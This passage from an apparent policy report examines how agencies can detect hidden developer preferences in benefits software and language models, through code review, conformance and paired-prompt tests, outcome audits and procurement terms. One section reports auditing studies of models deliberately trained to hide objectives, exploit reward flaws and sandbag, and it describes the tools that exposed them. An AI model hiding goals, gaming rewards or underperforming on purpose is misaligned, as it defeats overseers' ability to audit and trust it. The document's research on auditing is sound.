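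If the model is right, an agency cannot avoid the problem just by hiring people who do not care. An engineer who notices that the sixty-day rule will harm people fleeing abusive employers has probably made an effort to learn how applicants live. An indifferent engineer would not deliberately change the rule, but might code it badly without noticing.

The model applies less well to contractors, whose managers often assign staff to whichever project needs them. It also doesn't fit Fox and Cavanaugh, who had the strong views but not the expertise. McMahon found no sign that either had read the law governing the NEH, which lists several of the subjects they searched for as proper uses of NEH money.

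### Contractors' commercial motives

A software company usually has no opinion about who deserves food assistance. It wants to finish on budget and win the next contract, so it has more reason to hide mistakes than to hide values. Contractors tend to leave testing out of low bids, which also makes it less likely that a team member who does have an opinion will be caught imposing it.

The company may also prefer not to report what it finds. Suppose a manager discovers the engineer's edit a year after launch. If he tells the agency, it may demand compensation or look for another supplier. If he restores the proof requirement in the next routine update and calls the change a bug fix, the agency will probably welcome it. The engineer might quietly lose her job, and there would be no public record of what she did. This is another reason why the lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that such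 edits are rare.

Sometimes the company does have an interest in the policy. A fraud-detection vendor looks more effective when its product flags more people, especially if the agency does not check how many of them are honest. Its data scientists might set a low decision threshold for that reason and describe it as a technical default. Their motive would be commercial, so this would fail the second test, but it would harm wrongly accused claimants just as much. Tying payment to flagged cases would make matters worse, because the company would gain from every false accusation that nobody overturned.

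### AI systems as coders

Developers increasingly have AI systems write their code, as Lavingia did for part of his program. Such code could depart from its specification because of something in the AI system's training, without any developer intending it.

None of the cases above is known to have involved this, but it would be hard to notice. If a contractor's engineer asks a model to code the sixty-day rule and it produces a version that fails for some applicants, she may deliver the code without noticing the fault. She would not be covertly imposing her values, because she did not intend the fault. The threat of dismissal can deter people, but it has no obvious equivalent for a model. The agency would have to find the fault by testing the code.

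## Detection in rule-based and statistical systems

An agency looking for a hidden preference, whether a developer or an AI system caused it, has to start by finding a departure, meaning a case that the software handles differently from the law or the approved policy. Each of the several ways to do this misses some departures that another would catch, and none shows on its own whether anyone intended the departure.

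### Reading the code and its history

The most direct method is to match each rule in the program to the section of law or specification it comes from. In the food assistance tool, a reviewer would reach the line that accepts a tick in the box, look up the clause on people who left a job, and see that the clause requires written proof. She needs the source code, the specification, and enough knowledge of both law and programming to compare them. She should also trace each clause back to the code, because the first check would miss any rule the developer left out.

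This method is hard to apply to old systems like the Dutch ones, whose rules even IT experts could not separate from the rest of the program. It hardly works for a trained model, where no single line corresponds to a rule. It also misses a developer who interprets a vague term the way they prefer, because the clause supports more than one reading.

A reviewer can also check the stored code history, which normally gives the date, author and a short description of each change. Suspicious signs include an edit to an eligibility rule that nobody requested or approved, or one with a misleading description, such as "fixed page layout" for a change to an income limit. The history should also cover settings files, thresholds and training data, which teams often keep elsewhere. Even a complete history would not have exposed the food assistance engineer's lenient rule, because she wrote it into the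 first version. The reviewer must also rebuild the program from the stored code and compare it with the one in use, in case somebody altered only the running copy.

### Testing cases against the law

A conformance test checks whether software gives the result that the law or written policy requires for a given case. The tester can get the right answer from a lawyer or from an independent implementation, a second program that a separate team writes from the law without seeing the first.

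*Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (2024) describes how outsiders can do this to a benefits screening tool without seeing its code. They invent test households, enter them into the tool automatically, write their own program from the eligibility guidelines, and look for households on which the tool and the program disagree. A disagreement may just mean that the tool is out of date, since benefits rules change often. The mistake may also be in the outsiders' program. If the outsiders and the tool's developers misread the law in the same way, the tool and the program will agree and the test will miss the error.

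Choosing test cases at random is a poor way to find rare departures. If a departure affects a fraction *f* of cases, the chance that *n* random tests all miss it is (1 − *f*)^*n*. When *f* is 0.1%, 1,000 tests miss it 37% of the time and 3,000 tests miss it 5% of the time. In a programme with 500,000 applicants, a departure of that size would affect 500 people.

Tests at legal boundaries are much more efficient when the tester knows which rule to check. For the sixty-day rule, she could invent nine applicants who left their jobs 59, 60 or 61 days ago, three for each date: one with written proof, one with only a ticked box, and one with neither. At least one of the nine would expose the engineer's edit.

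But test cases drawn from the law's boundaries cover only the conditions the law contains. If a developer had told the program to reject applicants from one postcode, these nine cases would probably miss it, because the rule does not mention postcodes. A tester can look for this by changing one fact that should not matter and checking that the result stays the same. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* compares related cases in this way, so the tester does not need to know the right answer for each one. Eddie Tipton's lottery code would probably have passed all these tests, because its behaviour changed only on certain dates.

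### Spain's BOSCO case

Outsiders exposed faults in BOSCO with what amounted to a conformance test. BOSCO belongs to Spain's ministry for the ecological transition and decides who receives the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. Households apply to their electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO and passes on the result. No public employee is involved, according to Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022).

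After the government tightened the rules, existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018. Civio, a non-profit news organisation in Madrid, worked with Spain's competition regulator to build an online tool that people could use to check whether they were eligible. Some users then reported that their electricity company had turned them down even though they qualified according to the tool. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) mentions dozens of calls from people whom BOSCO had wrongly rejected.

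In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's source code, functional specification and test results. The ministry did not reply, so Civio complained to Spain's transparency council. In February 2019 the council granted access to the documents but not the code, which it considered protected intellectual property.

The documents were enough to explain some of the refusals. Large families qualify whatever their income, but BOSCO still tried to look up their tax records, and returned the message "Calculation can't be performed" if they had not consented. BOSCO also rejected people on widow's or widower's pensions who applied as pensioners, even if their income was low enough to qualify them by another route. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, an outside account of the dispute, reports more than half a million rejected applications but attributes only some of them to BOSCO.

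These accounts contain no evidence that a developer wanted these results. The ministry's documents described the faulty design, so this looks like an honest error. Civio found the faults only because people who had lost money complained. Complaints seldom reveal errors in applicants' favour, so an agency that tests its own software should include many applicants who are legally ineligible.

Civio still wanted the code so it could check for other errors. Courts ruled against it in December 2021 and April 2024 and, according to Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), ordered it to pay €3,500 in costs. The government's experts argued that attackers could study the code for weaknesses, then steal personal data or even mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers. The appeal court also accepted that BOSCO was only a tool within an administrative procedure, and that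 judges could still review whether each decision was lawful. Such a review may help an applicant who knows why BOSCO refused her, but a court that reviews one refusal at a time may never learn that thousands of others have the same cause.

Spain's Supreme Court reversed these rulings on 11 September 2025. Its judgment (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025) recognised a principle of "algorithmic transparency", which requires agencies to tell citizens the basics of how their automated systems work and may require them to release source code. Judges must weigh citizens' right to this information against specific risks. Civio (2025) explains that the court gave less weight to intellectual property because the government owned BOSCO and the program was not a commercial product. The court thought that designers could generally foresee security risks and guard against them, and that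 outside scrutiny might reveal weaknesses the ministry had missed. It also noted that BOSCO gave no reasons for its decisions and that an error in software has a "multiplier effect".

Some legal scholars also want broad access. In *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos*, Boix Palop (2026) argues for the deepest and most complete algorithmic transparency possible. At the Supreme Court hearing, Civio had offered to accept only the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could compare the conditions there with those in the law. Limiting access in this way would reduce the security risk, but the check could miss a departure from the law elsewhere, such as in the code that reads applicants' tax records.

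The government had still not handed over the code at the end of 2025, according to Civio's annual report. Vink (August 2026) reported in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio was preparing requests for other algorithms and planned to record which agencies refused to comply with the ruling. Cabo (2020), in *Fighting for Algorithmic Transparency in Spain*, had called BOSCO a good first case because it was simpler than a machine learning system, but the case still took seven years to win.

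### Proving that code follows the law

In formal verification, someone states exactly what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program does this for every possible input, not just the cases a test would cover. AI has made these proofs much easier to write, so an agency might hope to prove that its benefits software follows the law.

Programmers and lawyers using Catala, a programming language for legal texts, write each piece of code next to the legal text it implements. A compiler then translates the code into a form that a computer can run. The machine-checked proof in the 2021 paper on Catala covers only a central step of this translation. It gives an agency good reason to trust that the compiler will not alter its rules, but someone still has to compare the code with the statute. No well-known proof shows that a country's benefits or tax software as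 a whole matches its law.

AI cannot remove this difficulty just by writing proofs faster. Legislators write in ordinary language, but a proof can only compare a program with another formal statement. If the food assistance engineer had written that statement herself, she could have included her softer rule, and the proof would have succeeded.

Formal verification could still make a reviewer's work easier, because the formal statement may be much shorter than the program. An agency could also prove specific properties that officials understand, for example that an applicant's postcode never affects the result or that a lower income never makes a household ineligible. A proof of the first property would rule out the hidden postcode rule in every case.

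### Auditing outcomes

An outcome audit looks for patterns in a system's decisions that the policy does not explain. The auditor needs records of many decisions and information about the people affected, such as their age or where they live. The usual test of whether two groups have different approval rates requires about this many cases in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

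Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give the test a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Approval rates | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | About 385 |
| 60% and 57% | About 4,200 |
| 60% and 59% | About 37,800 |

A national agency can collect 4,200 cases easily, but a small county may take years. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. An auditor who makes 40 comparisons at the 5% significance level should expect about two apparent differences even if the system treats everyone alike.

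A real difference between the groups may have a lawful explanation, such as income. The audit can also miss a preference that does not follow any recorded characteristic. Agencies rarely record whether an applicant fled an abusive employer, so an auditor could not compare those applicants with others. She might still notice that the sixty-day rule hardly ever led to a refusal, and ask why.

An auditor who has the model can test it directly. In 2023 journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published an audit of a model that Rotterdam used between 2017 and 2021 to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations, using 315 pieces of information about each person. The journalists obtained the model through freedom of information requests, so they could score invented people and change one fact at a time.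 Being young, female, a parent or not fluent in Dutch tended to raise a person's risk score.

This kind of test does not need a large sample of decisions, because the same inputs always give the same score. It does not show how staff used the scores, or whether the city had good reasons for including each input. Nothing in the audit suggests that a developer had hidden anything from the city.

### Checking models and thresholds

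Because many models can be about equally accurate, an auditor can train alternatives and compare them with the deployed one. Suppose she trains 199 models on the same data, all as accurate as an agency's fraud model, and the agency's model flags a larger share of rural claimants than any of them. If the developer had picked one of the 200 models at random, the chance of picking the one that flags the largest share would be 0.5%, so the developer would need to explain the choice.

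There may be a good explanation. For example, caseworkers may find the chosen model easier to understand. The auditor also needs the training data, the original code and enough computing power to train the alternatives. Her comparison cannot reveal a preference built into all 200 models. If the developer chose a label that makes rural claimants look suspicious, every alternative trained on it will probably rate them as suspicious too.

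A reviewer can work out the value judgment that a decision threshold implies. When a model's scores are calibrated, a threshold of *t* implies that a false accusation is *t* / (1 − *t*) times as bad as a missed fraud. At a threshold of 0.2, the ratio is 0.25, so a missed fraud counts as four times as bad as a false accusation. The accountable official can say whether she agrees without knowing any statistics.

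The auditor should check the model's calibration before she asks about the threshold, because removing honest claims from the training data can make a threshold of 0.5 act like one of 0.1. She could investigate 500 real claims that scored close to 0.5. About 250 should be fraudulent if the scores are calibrated, but only about 50 if the threshold is acting like 0.1. Where the budget determines the threshold, the relative weight it gives to false accusations and missed fraud may not reflect anyone's judgment about those errors.

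### Why staff seldom notice

Many agencies rely on staff to catch a system's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents that call for people to review or make decisions in individual cases. Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot do this reliably, and that policymakers rarely cite evidence that they can. One known problem is that people rely too much on an algorithm's advice. Green also argues that human oversight creates a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame for bad decisions onto staff.

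Even a careful caseworker would struggle to notice a slanted tool, because she sees too few cases. If she handles 200 applications a year from each of two groups, and the tool approves 60% of one group and 57% of the other overall, the disadvantaged group will appear to do better in her own cases in about 27% of years, by chance. She also has no way of knowing what the tool would have recommended under the correct rule. If the tool selects which cases she reviews, she never sees the people it wrongly passed over.

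Staff differ in how far they resist a tool's slant. US immigration officers mostly followed the detention tool after it stopped recommending release, while staff in Allegheny County reduced the racial disparity that their algorithm alone would have produced. But the Allegheny staff could do this without knowing what caused the disparity.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, including with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public review and approval before adopting it. An agency could test its oversight by inserting 50 recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the staff correct. If they correct only ten, the agency should not rely on them to find a developer's hidden rule.

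### From a departure to intent

Suppose an auditor finds 20 departures in a benefits program, and 18 of them make benefits harder to get. If each departure were equally likely to go either way, the chance of 18 or more on that side would be

(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02%.

The three numbers in the brackets count the ways to get exactly 18, 19 and 20 harsh departures. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but a developer's preference is only one of several alternatives. An agency under budget pressure may fix the errors that cost it money and leave the ones that save it money. The teams that Escher and colleagues observed made the law harsher without realising it. Refused applicants also complain more than people who receive too much, so the auditor may have heard about more of the harsh errors. The calculation assumes that the departures are independent, but a programmer may have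 copied one mistake into 18 places.

Before seeing the pattern, the auditor might have thought budget pressure was 20 times as likely as a hidden preference. If both explanations would produce such a pattern equally often, the odds are still 20 to 1 after she sees it. To shift the odds toward a hidden preference, she needs evidence that is more likely if the developer knew about the departure and hid it.

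| Evidence | What it would help to show | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The developer described the rule correctly in an earlier message | Knowledge of the rule | They forgot it or confused two versions |
| The developer removed a test that the departure would fail | Knowledge of the departure | The test was faulty for another reason |
| The departure returned after someone corrected it | Knowledge, and perhaps persistence | A colleague restored an old file by mistake |
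| The developer told a friend that the rule was cruel and needed fixing | A policy preference | People complain about rules they still follow |
| The developer gave the change a misleading description or avoided review | Concealment | They were careless or in a hurry |
| The program behaves differently when someone tests it | Concealment | A team left in a setting meant for testing |
| The developer gave an official a false answer about the rule | Concealment | They misunderstood the question |

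Each item has a possible innocent explanation, but several together may not. Someone who misread the rule would not have described it correctly the week before, and someone with nothing to hide would have less reason to avoid review. The auditor also needs evidence about authority, because a message from the agency head asking for the change would show that the developer was following an order.

In the food assistance case, the engineer's blank log entry would prove little by itself, since developers forget to fill in logs. It would be stronger evidence if she had recorded a dozen trivial departures that month and left out only this one. A message from her to a colleague explaining the proof requirement would show that she had understood it.

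The agency should save the code history, logs and messages before it questions her, because she may be able to delete them. Before correcting the software, it should find the families who relied on the tool's answer, but it does not need to settle what she intended. It can then ask her, without accusing her, how the tool came to accept a tick. An honest mistake would be easy to admit at that point. If she says the agency approved the change, officials can check whether anyone did.

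## Detection in language models

Most of these methods depend on finding the rule that a program applies. Suppose an engineer who dislikes the sixty-day rule fine-tunes the language model that judges applicants' letters for the food assistance agency. In the training examples, she labels almost any excuse for leaving a job as acceptable, and she tells nobody. A reviewer who compares the code with the specification cannot find her preference, because it exists only in the model's weights.

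The agency can still give the model test letters, but the results are harder to interpret than those of an ordinary program. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same letter may pass on one run and fail on the next. The tester also has fewer exact thresholds to check. She can test a 60-day limit with letters that say 59, 60 and 61 days, but nobody can list every way a letter might describe a bad employer.

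Test results go out of date when the supplier replaces the model. An agency can avoid this by running its own fixed copy, but one that uses a supplier's online service may not control when the version changes. Testers may not know which model answered them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this happened in tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When the company's safeguards flagged a prompt in its own apps, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it. Anthropic's coding app recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured.

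### Prompts and change logs

An auditor can start with the parts of the system that people can read. She compares the running system prompt with the one the agency approved and checks the change log for unapproved edits like the one to Grok's prompt. She needs the complete text that reaches the model, because the software may add other instructions or facts about the applicant. To test the effect of a suspicious sentence, she can delete it and run the same letters again.

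Reassuring test results from a supplier's consumer app may not apply to the agency's version. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the company's own chat service uses a system prompt that tells Claude to be even-handed about politics. Customers who build software on Claude do not have to follow that standard and can configure the model to reflect their own values.

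A model can have a hidden preference even if its system prompt shows no sign of it. The engineer in the example put her preference into the training, so her system prompt could quote the sixty-day rule word for word.

### Paired prompts

In a paired-prompt test, the auditor gives the model two requests that differ in only one respect, such as a party, a social group or a policy, and compares the answers. Suppose she suspects that the food assistance model favours one party's supporters. She writes 400 letters from people who left a job because their manager harassed them over politics. Each letter has two versions, identical except that the applicant supports the Democrats in one and the Republicans in the other. The rule gives no reason to treat them differently. These results are invented:

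| | Model accepts the Republican version | Model rejects the Republican version |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepts the Democratic version | 262 | 34 |
| Model rejects the Democratic version | 20 | 84 |

The model accepts 74% of the Democratic letters and 70.5% of the Republican ones, a difference of 3.5 percentage points. Only the 54 pairs with mismatched answers contribute to it. If *n* is the number of pairs, *b* the number in which the model accepts only the Democratic version and *c* the number in which it accepts only the Republican one, the 95% margin of error is

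1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = 1.96 × √(54 − 0.49) / 400 ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points.

The true difference could lie between about −0.1 and 7.1 points, so the auditor cannot rule out that the model treats both parties alike. With 1,600 pairs and the same proportions, the margin of error would shrink to 1.8 points and the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

She should also run one version of each letter twice. If the model changes its answer on 45 of the 400 letters when the text is identical, most of the 54 mismatches probably come from randomness. But randomness should favour neither party in the long run, so if the mismatches in a large enough test mostly favoured one party, that would still need an explanation.

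A paired test can only detect the effect of something the auditor chose to vary. A test that varies only the party would miss the engineer's preference for leniency, since her model is equally lenient toward both parties. To detect that preference, the auditor needs a conformance test with repeated runs. For example, the auditor could run 100 letters that officials agree should fail through the model five times each. If the model accepts the letters in 60% of the runs, it is not applying the approved policy.

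Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests for essays, stories, jokes and arguments. The requests in each pair take opposing sides on one of 150 topics, mostly in American politics. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the two replies were similarly detailed, helpful and well supported. In November 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

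Sonnet was grading itself and its competitors, so Anthropic had other models regrade a sample. GPT-5's grades for even-handedness matched Sonnet's 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Claude ran with its prompt about even-handedness, but GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt, which weakens the comparison between models.

### Refusals by topic

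A model can also favour one side by refusing to help the other. The overall refusal rate can hide this. If a model refuses 5% of political requests, those refusals might be spread across every issue or all concern one side of one issue. The auditor therefore has to count refusals by topic and by side.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) did this for international conflicts, comparing how models responded to a scenario when the countries changed. Two Qwen3.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8%. Excluding pairs with refusals or rejected premises substantially reduced the measured bias of both Qwen models, so much of the unequal treatment came from whether they engaged with the scenario at all. The developer might have wanted to protect certain countries, but a general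 instruction to challenge false premises could have the same effect if the model applied it unevenly.

Evasive answers are harder to count. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two AI graders, GPT-5 and Claude, disagreed most about Llama 4. When one reply in a pair said only that the issue was complex and that people had different views, GPT-5 sometimes passed the pair while Claude failed it. An agency has to decide whether such a reply counts as help before it can measure how often its model refuses.

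At the food assistance agency, the auditor could check which letters the model leaves for a caseworker. If it leaves 30% of the letters that mention violence and 2% of the rest, the auditor would first check whether a safety filter is the cause.

### Versions, suppliers and published rules

An auditor can find out when a model's behaviour changed by running the same test on successive versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The scores for older models differ from those in earlier reports because Anthropic keeps updating its tests. An agency should therefore save its own test letters and use the same ones to test old and new versions. Investigators can use the timing of a sudden change to decide which training records to examine and whom to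 ask, though the change does not prove intent.

Comparing suppliers can reveal a model that behaves unlike the others, but it misses whatever the models have in common. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) generated about 74,000 passages with 11 models from five countries. It judged 14.5% of the pairs of arguments for and against a position to be lopsided, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change, and every model leaned the same way. Developers in five countries are unlikely to have all secretly planted the same preferences. Similar training text seems a better explanation, although the study did not test for it.

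In the same study, which covered 16 languages, the prompt's language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in the models' neutral position as the choice of model did. An agency that receives letters in Spanish should test the model in Spanish and not assume that switching suppliers will remove a slant.

The supplier's published rules give an auditor something closer to a specification. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test based on it, with about 500 questions, some neutral and some emotionally charged, on 100 topics. A grading model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and refusals without a valid reason. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's own reference answers, written to illustrate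 objectivity, did not score zero.

OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show signs of political bias. It acknowledges that the rate is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions. The figure is of little use for judging a model in a benefits office, where the model would make the same sort of decision thousands of times.

A departure from published rules is more informative than a slant alone, because the supplier has stated what it was trying to achieve. The departure could still be a failure of training. A general rule such as "be objective" also leaves developers a lot of room to follow their own preferences while appearing to comply.

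### Why measurements of slant disagree

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI objected that its developer interface, which Convovo used, does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

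A few days before the vote, Princeton University researchers studied ChatGPT itself in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary analysis. In the study, 160 people in five states asked election questions from their own accounts. Each person asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off, which let the researchers separate the effect of memory from random variation. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. With memory on, however, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. An auditor using a new account would have missed this small shift.

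Both results could be right. A model that leans slightly towards one party may choose that party's candidate almost every time it has to name one. OpenAI's objection matters less for government, since agencies often build on the developer interface. But an agency has no reason to ask a model whom to vote for, and a model's choice of senator may not predict how it reads a letter about a bad employer.

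*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) gives some support to this last doubt. Chatterjee gave eight models a well-known political questionnaire in 300 different ways. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the results depended heavily on the language, the wording of the instructions and the format of the answers. Giving models a political role affected other tasks, but the effects varied by task and did not follow simply from the role's political position. An agency will learn more from testing a model with realistic letters than from giving it a questionnaire.

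Grok's results also depend on the test. It scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) compared about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 Swedish political issues with the parties' positions. The other models mostly ended up near the middle, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. The two tests may have used different versions of Grok. They also measured different things, and a model that helps both sides equally well when asked can still lean one way when no side is specified.

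None of these studies examined how developers made their decisions, so none can establish intent, though some results make it more or less plausible. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models' views with those of German parties and found that larger models leaned further left. A slant that grows with size could easily be a by-product of training. The case for intent is stronger with Grok because, as Chalmers University of Technology points out, Musk has said he wants the model to be closer to his own outlook. But he said so publicly, so an agency that bought Grok could hardly claim he had concealed it.

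### The US evaluation of DeepSeek

The US government has tested Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, most of which measured ability. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of the party's inaccurate or misleading narratives as the American models did.

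The underlying rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so the slant must have been in the models themselves rather than in a filter in DeepSeek's online service.

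In a later test with more questions, the difference between languages was larger. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, reports that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. An agency that tested it only in English would have underestimated the problem. The spring 2026 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers a newer DeepSeek model and gives results for capability and cost, but no new score for political narratives.

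CAISI could detect the slant with these tests because it knew which narratives to look for. It cannot determine from the results whether a developer agreed with the party, obeyed a government order, or trained the model on Chinese text that already repeated the party's claims. CAISI also looked for only one government's narratives. The Commerce Secretary used the results to announce that "American AI dominates", so the department had an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to want the tests repeated independently. The comparison is still useful to an agency choosing a model, whatever caused the slant.

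### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can measure how well audits work by planting an objective in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four auditing teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read the replies. This suggests that access matters, but there were only four teams, and they also differed in skill and approach.

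A later exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), dealt with models that deliberately underperform on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that there too, auditors who could only send prompts and read replies had too little access to identify the models.

*AuditBench* replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that the researchers could repeat the exercise many times. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to reveal it, which produced 56 models. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was scepticism about laws regulating AI. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any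 of them was right.

| What the auditing agent could do, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue plain text outside the chat format, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Write the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
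| Adjust the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tools worked without looking inside the model, though they needed more control than a normal chat window offers. They take the model out of the role in which it learned to hide something. For example, one model gave people from Anthropic only positive feedback. When the agent had it write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had planted it. An auditor at the food assistance agency could similarly have the model write applicants' letters. If it kept producing feeble excuses, she would have a reason to check what the engineer had taught it.

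Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped with some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and ordinary chat revealed this in 1 of 16 attempts. A tool that describes the model's internal activity in words raised this to 14, and two of the tools that used a helper model raised it to 15. But one of these tools, the adjustment for honesty, often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

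The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. When they used documents describing the behaviour and the weaker training against confession, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts, averaged over all the tools. When they used example conversations and the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The engineer also taught her model with examples, so if she trained it to hide her preference as well, it could be among the harder models to catch.

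These rates do not predict how well government audits would work. A more capable auditor might do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, but preferences that develop during a model's main training may be harder to find than ones added afterwards. All 56 models had hidden behaviours, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would accuse an innocent developer. Testing alone cannot guarantee that a model has no hidden behaviour, however many prompts an auditor tries, because a developer could tie the behaviour to an input that nobody thinks to test.

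The tools in *AuditBench* did not give the agent access to the training data, which some of the teams in 2025 had. That access may be the most useful kind for detecting covert value imposition. In the food assistance case, the auditor could read the engineer's examples and see that they accept almost anything. She could also find out who chose them and what the agency had been told to expect, which no test of the finished model could reveal.

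### Whether models are too opaque to vet

At a July 2026 hearing in the Anthropic case, US government lawyers called these models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the defence department could not evaluate them as it would physical hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was not persuaded that this justified the department's actions. It noted that the record did not discuss the department's ability to test each model before deployment, or why such testing would fail to identify hidden biases.

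An agency can learn a lot about a language model without understanding its weights, even though nobody can inspect a model as they would a circuit board. With a few thousand paired prompts, the agency can detect a slant that affects a few percent of decisions. It can then compare the model with the previous version to see whether an update introduced the slant.

The department could have argued more narrowly from research like *AuditBench*, which suggests that auditors often miss a preference when someone has trained the model to conceal it. This argument would have answered the court's question about why testing might fail, though it would apply equally to every other supplier. A contractual right to test would help with any supplier, provided it covers the training data and the kinds of access that made a difference in these experiments.

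## What procurement rules can prevent

An agency that wants to test a supplier's system has to write that right into the contract. Purchasing law mostly protects price and fair competition, as Mulligan and Bamberger complained, but it lets agencies add terms that make a hidden preference harder to plant or easier to find.

### Terms an agency can ask for

The contract for the food assistance tool could begin with a list of design choices that need a named official's approval. The list might include what counts as written proof, what the program does when an income record is missing, and the wording of any system prompt that affects eligibility. The contractor would need a new signature to change any of them. Engineers usually end up making policy through choices like these. Requiring approval guards against that and settles in advance whether an engineer has the authority to make them. The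 list has to be short, because an official who receives 800 choices will sign them without reading them.

For the remaining choices, the contract can require the contractor to document what it chose, why, and which data and tests it relied on. This protects the step from specification to code, though it works much better against carelessness than against lying. Even so, if an engineer lied in the document, an investigator would have a false statement in the engineer's name, which is stronger evidence than a blank log entry.

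Access to the source code lets someone compare the document with the program. The contract should also cover the code's history and the instructions for building the program, and for a language model, the prompts and fine-tuning examples. A supplier worried about its trade secrets may prefer escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy and releases it under agreed conditions. Those conditions are often limited to bankruptcy or the end of technical support, so an agency that suspects a hidden rule couldn't get the code. The agency should make an investigation another condition for release, and have someone check that the copy in escrow produces the program that is running.

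The contract term most likely to have caught the engineer requires different companies to build and test the system. The agency pays the testing company directly, and that company writes conformance tests from the law and the approved choices without showing them to the builder. Such tests would probably have exposed her edit before launch.

The contract can require the supplier to report changes made after launch, so that the agency knows when to test again. This works only if the supplier knows about a change and admits it. Audit rights avoid that dependence if they let the agency run its own tests, read the logs and question the people who did the work. They should also cover subcontractors and continue after the contract ends, because a hidden rule can still be in use then.

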